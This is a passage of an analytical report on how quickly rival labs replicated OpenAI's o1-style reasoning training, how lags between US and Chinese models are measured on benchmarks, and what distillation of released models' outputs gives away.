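DeepSeek's figures for the training data don't quite fit together either. At 32 problems a step, R1-Zero trained on about 333,000 problems, counting repeats, which DeepSeek describes as 1.6 passes through the data. That implies a collection of about 208,000 problems, but the list adds up to only 88,000. Either the list is incomplete or DeepSeek counted differently.

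### What other teams could repeat

The basic method was easy to repeat. Five days after R1's release, researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology published a small version. According to Mercer and colleagues, they took Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba mathematics model about a hundredth the size of V3, and trained it on 8,000 problems. Its AIME score doubled from 16.7% to 33.3%, and its solutions grew longer and began to include self-correction, as R1-Zero's had. The researchers used PPO instead of GRPO, so even the algorithm was replaceable. The reward rule and the update can fit in a few hundred lines of code.

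Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released a reasoning model called Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1. Kimi k1.5 was also trained with reinforcement learning, and it scored 77.5% on the AIME. The two same-day releases are good evidence that any strong team that looked for the method could have found it.

The method might have been within reach even before o1. DeepSeek tried it on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before any reasoning model was available to learn from. The trained model scored 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own chat version. Perhaps the most useful thing OpenAI's rivals learned from it was that this kind of training was worth scaling up.

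The base model was much harder to replace. DeepSeek's first attempts, with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, produced no meaningful improvement on the AIME because the models repeated themselves as their answers got longer. DeepSeek also ran the training for more than 10,000 steps on an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters, which reached 47.0%, against R1-Zero's 77.9%. The recipe was almost the same, so most of the 31-point difference probably came from R1-Zero's base model, V3. Some researchers said they had tried such methods two years earlier with much worse results, and Mercer and colleagues report the assumption that the base models hadn't been good enough.

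Keeping the training stable was also hard. In *DAPO* (March 2025), researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University complained that OpenAI and DeepSeek had concealed key details and that others were still struggling to reproduce their results. They published four changes to the method, along with their code and data. With these changes, they got the same 32-billion-parameter model to 50% on the AIME in half as many steps as DeepSeek had used. Outsiders therefore needed about two months to beat DeepSeek's score for a model of that size, and they were still far behind R1.

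The copiers also had to find varied tasks. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on real software engineering because checking each attempt took too long, and R1 beat V3 by only about seven points on a test of fixing bugs in real projects. One commentator, Teortaxes, thought DeepSeek's next model would need a thousand more engineers, "Not geniuses and wizards", to create varied problems that software could check. That is a matter of money and organisation, and a company can buy some of the tasks from others. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* counts more than 35 companies that sell training environments. Some of these companies pay developers abroad to build copies of sites such as DoorDash for models to practise on.

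### Compact ideas and tacit knowledge

People who think secrets spread quickly usually have in mind compact ideas that anyone can pass on in a sentence, such as rewarding correct answers and ignoring the reasoning. People who expect leads to last put more weight on tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to write down and is learned mainly through experience or from other people. Some scholars have made the same argument about designing nuclear weapons. Data, environments and training software also spread slowly, but because they take a lot of work to build.

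Nathan Lambert is a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes its methods. According to Latent Space's *The RLVR Revolution* (2025), his Tülu 3 paper was the first to propose reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the general name for what R1-Zero did. In October 2025 some employees of leading companies said that GRPO was far behind what they used. Lambert replied in Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025) that only the plain version was far behind. He thought the companies' secret was how they worked out which tricks suited their own models and data. He called scaling up reinforcement learning a simple idea that is hard to copy, because academics lacked stable software and enough compute for experiments. He also thought that leading companies could open up sizeable gaps quickly, but that the information tended to leak out and other people reproduced the work.

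He was writing about the first large public study of the subject. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, described the field as "more art than science". They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, about four times what DeepSeek spent on R1-Zero and on better chips, to find out how different recipes behave as training continues. They found that this curve fits well:

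success rate = starting rate + (ceiling − starting rate) ÷ (1 + (midpoint ÷ compute)^steepness)

The ceiling is the best success rate the recipe can reach, and the midpoint is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. Some recipes do well early and then stall. In an invented example, recipes A and B both start at 30% and have a steepness of 1. Recipe A has a ceiling of 50% and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours, and recipe B has a ceiling of 60% and a midpoint of 3,000.

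| GPU-hours | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40.0% | 37.5% |
| 3,000 | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| 30,000 | 49.4% | 57.3% |

A team that could run only the smallest test would choose the wrong recipe. Khatri and colleagues saw this happen with real methods. The same problem may explain why the choice of algorithm seemed unimportant to people working with small models in early 2025. In the larger study, two newer algorithms had much higher ceilings than DAPO.

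One of the most valuable changes was to use more precise numbers in the last layer of the model, rather than a new algorithm. The software that writes the solutions and the software that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same words, and the training is sensitive to the difference. The extra precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. MiniMax had found the problem and published the fix earlier in 2025. The fix spreads easily because it takes one sentence to explain. The hard part was discovering that rounding errors were to blame. Much of what people call tacit knowledge may also be hard to discover but easy to explain, so a single departing employee could take a lot of it to a rival.

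Other know-how is harder to transfer. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) describes a team that tuned its settings on an early version of its model and improved the AIME score by about 18%. When it used the same settings on a stronger version with the same design, the score stayed flat or fell. If a recipe can fail to transfer between two versions of one model, a stolen recipe might not help a rival much unless the rival has the people and compute to tune it again.

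Published tricks can also backfire. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) lists among its failed attempts a filter for repetitive answers, borrowed from another team's report. The filter flagged useful checking as repetition, such as when the model ran two similar calculations to verify a result, and the model's reasoning got worse.

Such reports, and the list of failures in DeepSeek's paper, are gradually putting tacit knowledge into writing. The longest example is Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026), a free book of more than 600 pages about training runs on one or a few GPUs. Verma had eight papers open one night while a run was collapsing, and none explained what to do. In another run, the model's reward rose for 1,302 steps while its accuracy fell. The book came out 18 months after R1, which gives a rough idea of how long this kind of knowledge takes to reach the public.

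Even then, some of the science was unfinished. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested formulas for predicting the results of more reinforcement learning. The predictions were very reliable for up to twice the compute in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning. A company that wants to use ten times as much compute must still rely largely on its own experience.

Rishabh Agarwal, who worked on the scaling study at Meta and later joined the start-up Periodic Labs, says in the slides for Periodic Labs' *Scaling RL at the Frontier* that the algorithm is simple but making it work reliably on models with a trillion parameters is hard. But his company uses free software for much of the engineering and starts from open-weight models, since a start-up can now download the strong base model that DeepSeek had to build.

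This evidence mostly comes from universities, small companies and individuals, so it shows more about how far they trail the leading companies than about the gaps between those companies. Mertens and colleagues' measure of company-specific technique includes good data and good engineering as well as clever ideas, so it can't show how much of any gap is tacit knowledge. If Anthropic reproduced o1's kind of model within two weeks, as Epoch AI heard, it already had most of the know-how it needed. Tacit knowledge therefore seems to protect a handful of rich companies from everyone else better than it protects them from each other.

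### How typical o1 was

It was probably normal for a method like o1's to be simple. Brundage thought OpenAI's rivals had been copying fairly simple recipes since GPT-2, and Khatri and colleagues got their best results by combining methods that others had already published. Lambert expects most of the key ideas to be public at any given time, but few groups to be able to put them all together.

A crude copy of o1 worked unusually well. Lambert notes that a model often makes about 80% of its gain in the first few steps of reinforcement learning, and that the rest comes slowly. DeepSeek could therefore get most of the benefit before solving the problems that occupied researchers for the rest of 2025. An advance that worked well only after months of careful tuning would be harder to copy, even if everybody knew the idea behind it.

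There are a few partial examples of advances that were hard to copy. The academic team that copied AlphaFold 2 had not fully matched it when DeepMind published its method, so nobody found out how long a full match would have taken. Lambert's example is mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word. Google was using this design by 2020, but according to Lambert, open implementations still lagged far behind those of the leading companies in late 2025. That gap held back academics and open-source developers but didn't stop DeepSeek, whose V3 is a mixture-of-experts model.

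There is no documented case of well-funded rivals trying for years to match a secret method for training language models and failing. This is weak evidence that such secrets are uncommon, because large language models have been commercially important for only a few years and a company with such a secret would have every reason not to mention it. OpenAI's ten months of work before it announced o1 became public only because it eventually released the model and people talked.

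## Whether the frontier stayed ahead of the copiers

OpenAI announced its o3 model 31 days before DeepSeek released R1, so DeepSeek caught up with o1 when OpenAI was already replacing it. People who think the copying of o1 proves little often point to this. How much it matters depends on how far ahead o3 was and how long other companies then took to match it.

### Two versions of o3

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, but the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model. DeepSeek released an updated R1 six weeks later, on 28 May. The table compares all four models on the 2024 AIME, on SWE-bench Verified (a test of fixing bugs in real software projects) and on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

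| Test | o3 as announced | o3 as released | R1, January 2025 | R1, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 96.7% | 91.6% | 79.8% | 91.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 69.1% | 49.2% | 57.6% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% | 53% | 15.8% | 21.2% |

ARC Prize ran the puzzle tests. OpenAI and DeepSeek ran the others themselves, and they used different software around the model on the bug-fixing test, so a difference of two or three points there means little.

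OpenAI never released the o3 model it announced in December. The o3 that customers got did worse on all three tests, with by far the largest drop on the puzzles. The December model scored 75.7% on the puzzles within ARC Prize's spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. OpenAI had also trained it on most of ARC Prize's public practice puzzles. Scores dropped similarly on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI keeps mostly unpublished. OpenAI announced a score of about 25%, and Epoch AI later measured about 10% for the released model. OpenAI may have let the December model work for longer, and OpenAI and Epoch AI used different selections of problems.

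Six weeks after o3 went on sale, the updated R1 had matched it on the AIME, but the exam could hardly distinguish the two models because each missed only two or three of the 30 problems. R1 was still 11.5 points behind on fixing bugs and solved fewer than half as many of the puzzles, so the AIME result alone overstates how fully DeepSeek had copied o3.

### How long each leader stayed ahead

The Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure, gives a much longer lag. It combines scores from many tests into one number, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI publishes the scores and release dates of models up to August 2026, which is enough to work out how long each leading model stayed ahead.

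R1 scored 139.7 on this index, above o1-preview (135.8) but below o1 (142.7), and the margins of error for R1 and o1 don't overlap. The first Chinese model to beat o1 was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, 220 days after o1 became available to outside developers. The first to beat the released version of o3 was Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, in January 2026, 286 days after o3's release.

Measured from when OpenAI first published scores, the lags are 316 days for o1 and 403 for o3. Measured from release, and counting a score within a point as a match, they are 162 and 204 days. By either measure, followers took between a quarter and a third longer to match o3 than o1.

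The next table extends the record to 1 September 2026. It leaves out o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro, which barely improved on earlier models, and Claude Fable 5, which nobody had yet beaten.

| Leading model | Days until a rival American company beat it | Days until a Chinese company beat it |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | 131 (Google) | 130 (DeepSeek) |
| o1, December 2024 | 104 (Google) | 220 (Alibaba) |
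| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 16 (OpenAI) | 116 (Alibaba) |
| o3, April 2025 | 216 (Google) | 286 (Moonshot AI) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 103 (Google) | 243 (Z.ai) |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 23 (OpenAI) | 182 (Alibaba) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 126 (Anthropic) | 217 (Moonshot AI) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 112 (Anthropic) | 161 (Moonshot AI) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 96 (Anthropic) | not after 180 |
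| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 47 (Anthropic) | not after 131 |

The middle column matters more for whether one company can pull far ahead of all the others. American rivals usually needed three or four months to catch up. The longest lead in that column is o3's, at 216 days, and even that overstates OpenAI's lead, because Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, came within 0.2 points of o3 after only 84 days. No company in the table kept a clear lead over its richest competitors for a year.

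Chinese companies usually took six or seven months to match the best American models. They fell furthest behind with o3, and by July 2026 they had shortened the lag to about five months. These figures are rough because companies release models at irregular intervals and the scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the score of Kimi K3, the best Chinese model of that summer, runs from 154.7 to 159.7. The best American models gain about 14 points a year, so that 5-point range equals about four months of progress.

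### Three per cent or nine months

Estimates of the Chinese lag in late 2026 seemed hard to reconcile. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial news company's research arm, put the gap at about 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). In late November, Ahmed warned that it might grow to as much as nine months.

The 3% is the latest in a series of Bloomberg Intelligence estimates. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports an average gap of 10% to 15% over the previous year, then 9% in May and 6% in June. It mentions LiveBench, a ranking of language models, but neither it nor the article reporting the 3% explains how Bloomberg Intelligence calculates the percentage. Stanford University's AI Index, covered in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), put the gap at 2.7%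 in March, when Bloomberg Intelligence had it at 9% or more. The two percentages measure different things, so they can't be compared with each other or with a gap measured in months.

Epoch AI's index can be used to measure the same gap in all three ways. In this table, the lag in months is the time since an American model first beat the best Chinese model's score.

| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap in points | Gap as a percentage | Lag in months |
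|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | o1 | R1 | 3.0 | 2.1% | 1.1 |
| 28 May 2025 | o3 | R1, updated | 5.1 | 3.5% | 5.3 |
| 1 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6.6 | 4.3% | 7.5 |
| 24 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Kimi K2.6 | 10.7 | 6.6% | 5.2 |
| 16 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K3 | 5.2 | 3.2% | 4.4 |

The gap in July 2026 was about 3%, or more than four months. The percentage means very little because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Epoch AI could add 1,000 to every score without changing anything about the models, and the July gap would shrink to 0.4%. How the gap changes over time is more informative than its size, and Bloomberg Intelligence and Epoch AI both show the gap narrowing quickly in mid-2026.

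Ahmed's nine months is the upper end of a forecast, so it doesn't contradict a small gap in October. The closest measurement is eight months, which American government testers estimated in the spring for DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the gap between American and Chinese models had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks" after new releases from Moonshot AI and Alibaba, which owns Chow's newspaper. Such an estimate could come from comparing Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, released seven weeks earlier. Kimi K3 won on 30 of the 35 tests that Moonshot AI published, according to scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. But Opus 4.8 was not the best American model even when it came out, because GPT-5.4 Pro had been ahead of both on Epoch AI's index since March.

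The measured lag also depends on which followers are counted. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used Epoch AI's index to compare open-weight models with closed ones from January 2026 onwards. The average gap was four months, or 8 points, up from three months in their previous estimate. They compared those 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The two durations differ because the frontier rose unusually fast in the winter and spring of 2026. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average, but that figure covers 2023 to 2025 and includes a gap of 14 months.

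### Tests the followers could not prepare for

All these comparisons may be flawed, because a company that wants to look as if it has caught up can train its model on questions like those in well-known tests. The model will then score higher than its real ability warrants. Epoch AI thinks distilled models may be especially prone to this.

Governments have looked for it. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine sets of tasks, two of which DeepSeek could not have trained on. CAISI gave each model an ability rating and each task a difficulty rating, chosen to fit the results as closely as possible to this formula:

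chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) ÷ 400))

V4 Pro scored 800 for ability and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds of success by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro completes half the time. V4 Pro was about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as models that were two months old. The six-month difference between these two estimates therefore came from the choice of tests.

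CAISI repeated the exercise in July with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). This table combines results from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) with the earlier ones. In PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished test, a model must rewrite a program in another language. CTF-Archive is a public set of hacking challenges.

| Test | Public? | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
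| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | Yes | 100% | 97% | 99% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Yes | 96% | 90% | 91% |
| Fixing bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | Yes | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Hacking (CTF-Archive) | Yes | 71% | 32% | 39% |
| Rewriting programs (PortBench) | No | 78% | 44% | 42% |

Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7, then two months old, and Opus 4.8, then three weeks old. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored well below Opus 4.6, which is older than both. CAISI judged it about level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then six months old.

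Preparation for public tests probably explains some of why the gap is wider on some tests than on others, and ceilings on the easier tests explain a good deal more. The gap on PortBench looks like evidence that Chinese companies prepared their models for public tests, but the gap is just as wide on CTF-Archive, which anyone can download. Both of these tests are hard, whereas every model scores close to 100% on the mathematics test, which leaves little room for a gap. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, had nearly the same pattern of scores as V4 Pro, with 73% on fixing bugs, 32% on hacking and 41% on PortBench.

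The measured gap between a distilled model and the original depends heavily on the test. DeepSeek trained a model with 7 billion parameters, less than a fifth the size of R1's active part, on R1's outputs. According to Epoch AI's article, the smaller model scored 92.8% on a common mathematics test, close to R1's 97.3%, but 49.1% on GPQA, compared with 71.5% for R1.

The widest gaps are in cybersecurity. British and American government testers concluded in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that Kimi K3 was significantly below the best models. One test gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and asks it to build attacks. The leading American models scored 76.2% on average and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models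 gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 never did. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers could not have used all of that ability, but a decisive advantage depends more on what the company itself can do.

CAISI has a stake in the answer. NIST, its parent agency, describes an earlier DeepSeek evaluation as a response to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which tells CAISI to publish assessments of Chinese models. But CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and V4 Pro's score on Epoch AI's index, just below GPT-5's, is consistent with CAISI's findings. Aigazine's *Chinese AI models trail frontier systems by 7 months on math benchmarks* reports that Chinese open-weight models also lagged by about seven months on Epoch AI's tests of difficult mathematics. The estimates of a lag of a few weeks depend heavily on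 tests that followers chose or on which top models already score close to the maximum.

### Amodei's prediction

Amodei expected the period when companies could match the leaders cheaply to end soon after R1, and he looked right for the rest of 2025. Chinese companies had taken 130 days to beat o1-preview, but they took 286 to beat o3 and 243 to beat GPT-5. In early 2026 the head of Zhipu AI, Tang Jie, said that the gap might "actually be widening" (quoted by Epoch AI), and by late April it had reached 10.7 points on the index, the widest in the table above.

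The gap then halved in under three months. This should not have happened if the growing cost of reinforcement learning were enough to shut followers out, since American companies were spending far more on it by then. But Amodei's claim was mainly about matching the frontier cheaply, and the companies that kept up were no longer doing that. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than four times as many as R1. The record since early 2025 fits his explanation of R1 fairly well, but not the stronger conclusion some of his readers drew, that Chinese companies would fall steadily further behind.

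His prediction also assumed that Chinese companies had reached parity with American ones. R1 had matched o1 on some tests, but as of September 2026 no Chinese company had ever matched the best American model on Epoch AI's broader index.

### What a steady lag means

The gap widened during 2025, peaked in the winter or spring of 2026, depending on whether it is measured in months or points, and then narrowed. In July 2026 it was 5.2 points and 4.4 months, about the same as in May 2025, when it was 5.1 points and 5.3 months. Bloomberg Intelligence's figures suggest that it narrowed further in the autumn.

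A rival eventually beat almost every leading model, usually within a few months, which some people cite as evidence that no company can pull away. Others think followers never catch up, because the leader had nearly always released something better by then. Both patterns are consistent with a constant lag. The two sides disagree about whether the leader could do something decisive during the months it is ahead, and knowing the length of the lag isn't enough to settle that.

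The same lag in time can also mean a larger gap in capability. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models and has risen by about 14 points a year since o1. A seven-month lag therefore meant a gap of about 3.5 points at the old rate and means a gap of about 8 points at the new one.

A steady lag also doesn't show that followers could have made the same progress alone. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish what Chinese companies built with their own chips, people and data from what they got from the United States through smuggled chips, spying, distillation and the use of American models in their work. tilmanr and Schaeffer think the important question is how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. As in Gan's model, the answer depends on how much followers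 learn from the leader, which the measured lag doesn't show. The lag also counts only models that companies have released or let outsiders test.

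## What a public release gives away

Rivals can only catch up with abilities they know about. When a company releases a model, its rivals learn that the model's abilities are possible, get some clues about how the company achieved them, and can collect the model's answers to train on. If DeepSeek matched o1 mainly by using what OpenAI had released, a company could slow its rivals down by releasing less. But if DeepSeek only needed to hear that o1 existed, withholding the model would have gained OpenAI very little unless it had also kept the model's existence secret.

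### What outsiders could see in o1

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call an insight observable if outsiders can detect or infer it from how a system behaves or from other signals. Outsiders can sometimes work out part of a model's design from its test scores, answers and response times, but a subtle training trick may produce no signs they can detect. The paper gives the concept of reasoning models as an example of an insight that outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer.

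Anyone who used o1 could see that it spent a long time on hard questions and could read a summary of its reasoning. OpenAI's graphs showed scores rising with the compute the model used. OpenAI also charged developers for the hidden reasoning, as Willison noted when o1-preview came out, so they could tell roughly how much the model had written before each answer.

Outsiders could see the concept but not how OpenAI had scored the reasoning. In this case the concept was nearly enough to copy the model, because the recipe turned out to be simple.

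Most algorithmic secrets are probably much harder to observe. If a company finds a better way to filter its training text, customers see a slightly better or cheaper model but can't tell why. Amodei's compute multipliers are mostly of this kind. How quickly rivals matched o1 is therefore weak evidence of how long such a secret would last, although a single multiplier of 1.2 also gives a much smaller advantage than o1's method did.

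Observability affects an insight's shelf life, which is how long it gives its holder an advantage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some insights stay valuable for only weeks and others for years. A rival is more likely to make the same discovery once it knows there is something to discover. No rival showed anything comparable during OpenAI's ten months of secret work on o1, but after the announcement DeepSeek took 130 days to produce something similar, and Anthropic perhaps two weeks.

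### Knowing that it can be done

Epoch AI thinks that after an AI breakthrough, other companies may realise they can do the same thing and put a lot of effort into it. It compares this to running a mile in under four minutes, which runners had tried to do for years before Roger Bannister managed it in May 1954. John Landy did it 46 days later.

A rival's release can persuade a company to run an experiment even if it reveals nothing about the method. Suppose the experiment costs $10 million and success would be worth $50 million. A company that gives it a 10% chance of working expects to get $5 million back, so it spends its money on something else. Then a rival shows that it can be done. If the company now puts its own chances at 60%, it expects to get $30 million back and should start immediately.

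AlphaFold 2 is a cleaner example than o1, because nobody outside DeepMind could use it or train on its answers. DeepMind demonstrated it in a protein-structure contest in late 2020. The academics who built RoseTTAFold knew that AlphaFold 2 predicted a structure directly from sets of related protein sequences, that it used attention (the core mechanism of transformers), and that one part of it handled rotations in space consistently. They didn't know its detailed architecture, exactly what DeepMind had trained it to optimise, or its training tricks.

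DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's full methods and code on 15 July 2021, the same day that RoseTTAFold came out. The academics had trained RoseTTAFold on 64 GPUs for four weeks, or about 43,000 GPU-hours, and it still scored about ten points below AlphaFold 2. A demonstration and an outline of the design were therefore enough for a small team to get most of the way to AlphaFold 2's performance in seven months, though they might not have been enough to match it.

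### What the answers are worth

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning partly so that rivals couldn't train on it. DeepSeek's experiments with R1 show how much rivals could gain from such training. DeepSeek trained several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on R1's answers, including the full reasoning. Epoch AI compares their scores on the AIME, GPQA and MATH, a common mathematics test.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
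|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen trained on R1's answers | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen trained on R1's answers | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen trained on R1's answers | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen trained on R1's answers | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

When DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to teach a Qwen model of the second row's size to reason for itself, the model reached only 47.0% on the AIME. A Qwen model of the same size trained on R1's answers scored 72.6% and, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, beat o1-mini on every test DeepSeek tried. With a modest base model, copying a strong model's reasoning worked much better than repeating the method that had produced the strong model.

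The copying took surprisingly little data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. Anthropic charges $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5, according to Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). At that price, 4 billion tokens would cost $200,000, although a buyer wouldn't necessarily get the model's reasoning.

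Distillation has limits. The smaller models in the table are worse, and none is better than R1. Epoch AI thinks distillation mainly helps a company catch up, and that a company still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning if it wants a model that reasons well in many kinds of task. The best evidence that distillation reduces the training needed to do well on a wide range of tests is also patchy. Olmo 3, an open model trained partly by distillation, beat the best open models of its size with about a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation may not explain all of that.

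### What the Chinese companies took

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, its AI model. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from IP addresses, payment details and other data attached to the requests, and had traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek.

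Nathan Lambert suggested that each exchange might contain about 10,000 tokens. The table uses his guess to compare the amounts with the 4 billion tokens DeepSeek used to distil R1.

| Company | Exchanges, at least | Tokens, roughly | Compared with the R1 distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | 0.4 times |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 34 billion | 8.5 times |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | 32.5 times |

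If Lambert's guess is about right, MiniMax had far more exchanges than it needed to make a real difference to a model, and DeepSeek had fairly few. But the number of exchanges doesn't fully measure their value. Anthropic said that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade other answers, which would help with reinforcement learning on tasks that software can't check. It said DeepSeek had also asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Competitors can therefore get an imitation of a model's reasoning even if the company that made it hides the original.

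Distillers can move quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

American officials went further that summer. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology policy chief, accused Moonshot AI of large-scale distillation of Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026) accusing six companies of distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said the companies had taken billions of tokens since at least late 2024.

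The companies have said little in response. None of the three that Anthropic named had replied when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, and none of the six replied immediately in September, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the September claims groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral practice. American companies also distill Chinese models. Thinking Machines, for example, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to produce some of the early training data for its Inkling model.

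One Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, did give Kratsios a specific answer. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* quotes him as saying that Fable came out on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July. He joked that if the accusation were true, Moonshot had researched, distilled, trained and released a frontier model in 15 days and deserved a world record.

Xia's dates may understate the time Moonshot had. Epoch AI's capabilities index implies that Fable 5 came out around 9 June, which would give Moonshot 37 days. That is still far too short to train a large model from scratch, so most of K3's ability must have come from elsewhere, but it is long enough to collect answers and use them in the last stages of training. Xia's joke is therefore a good reply to the claim that K3 is simply a copy of Fable 5, but it does little to rebut the claim that Fable 5's answers improved K3. In *AI experts blast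 US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reports that other researchers said there was no evidence for any of the distillation claims about K3.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and it said the campaigns showed the need for export controls, which it supports. But its accusations are fairly detailed, and the companies haven't rebutted them in detail. It seems likely that Chinese companies have trained on a lot of output from American models since 2025, but it's much less clear how much worse their models would be without it.

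### Whether R1 needed o1's answers

The evidence that distillation explains R1 is weaker. OpenAI suspected in January 2025 that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs, and in February 2026 it told a House committee that DeepSeek's employees had bypassed its access restrictions to collect those outputs, according to Just Security. DeepSeek told the referees of its *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American.

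DeepSeek admits to a less direct kind of copying. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company's statement that some web pages in V3's training text contained many answers from OpenAI's models. V3 may have learned something from these answers, as would any model trained on the web at that time. The answers would have come mostly from OpenAI's ordinary chat models, since o1-preview had been out for only a few months and its reasoning never appeared in public.

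The security agencies said DeepSeek distilled 12 American models to train R1 and V3. But at least eight of the 12, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out after R1. GPT-5 came out after mid-2025, when the agencies said this distillation ended. The agencies may have been counting later updates to R1 and V3. Of the models that came out before R1, GPT-4 and GPT-4o are not reasoning models, and o1 isn't on the list.

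DeepSeek may still have used o1's final answers, for instance to check the reference answers to its training problems. It didn't need o1's reasoning, because R1-Zero had learned without any worked examples. DeepSeek matched o1 on mathematics even though OpenAI had hidden the chain of thought, the most valuable thing a distiller could have taken.

Hiding its model's reasoning did little to stop a strong rival, but it probably protected OpenAI for about four months from companies that couldn't have done the reinforcement learning themselves. Those companies had to wait for R1, which showed its reasoning to everyone.

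### Models that companies held back

A company can also announce what a model can do without letting the public use it. Outsiders get proof that the capability is possible and perhaps a few hints, but they can't test the model or train on its answers. Three recent cases give some idea of how much difference withholding access makes.

| Model | Made known | Who could use it at first | How rivals compared |
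|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's olympiad model | 19 July 2025 | OpenAI | Google DeepMind had the same score 2 days later, and DeepSeek 131 days later |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Launch partners and over 40 other organisations | GPT-5.5 was well behind at finding and exploiting software flaws later that month, and Kimi K3 was still behind the best American models after 100 days |
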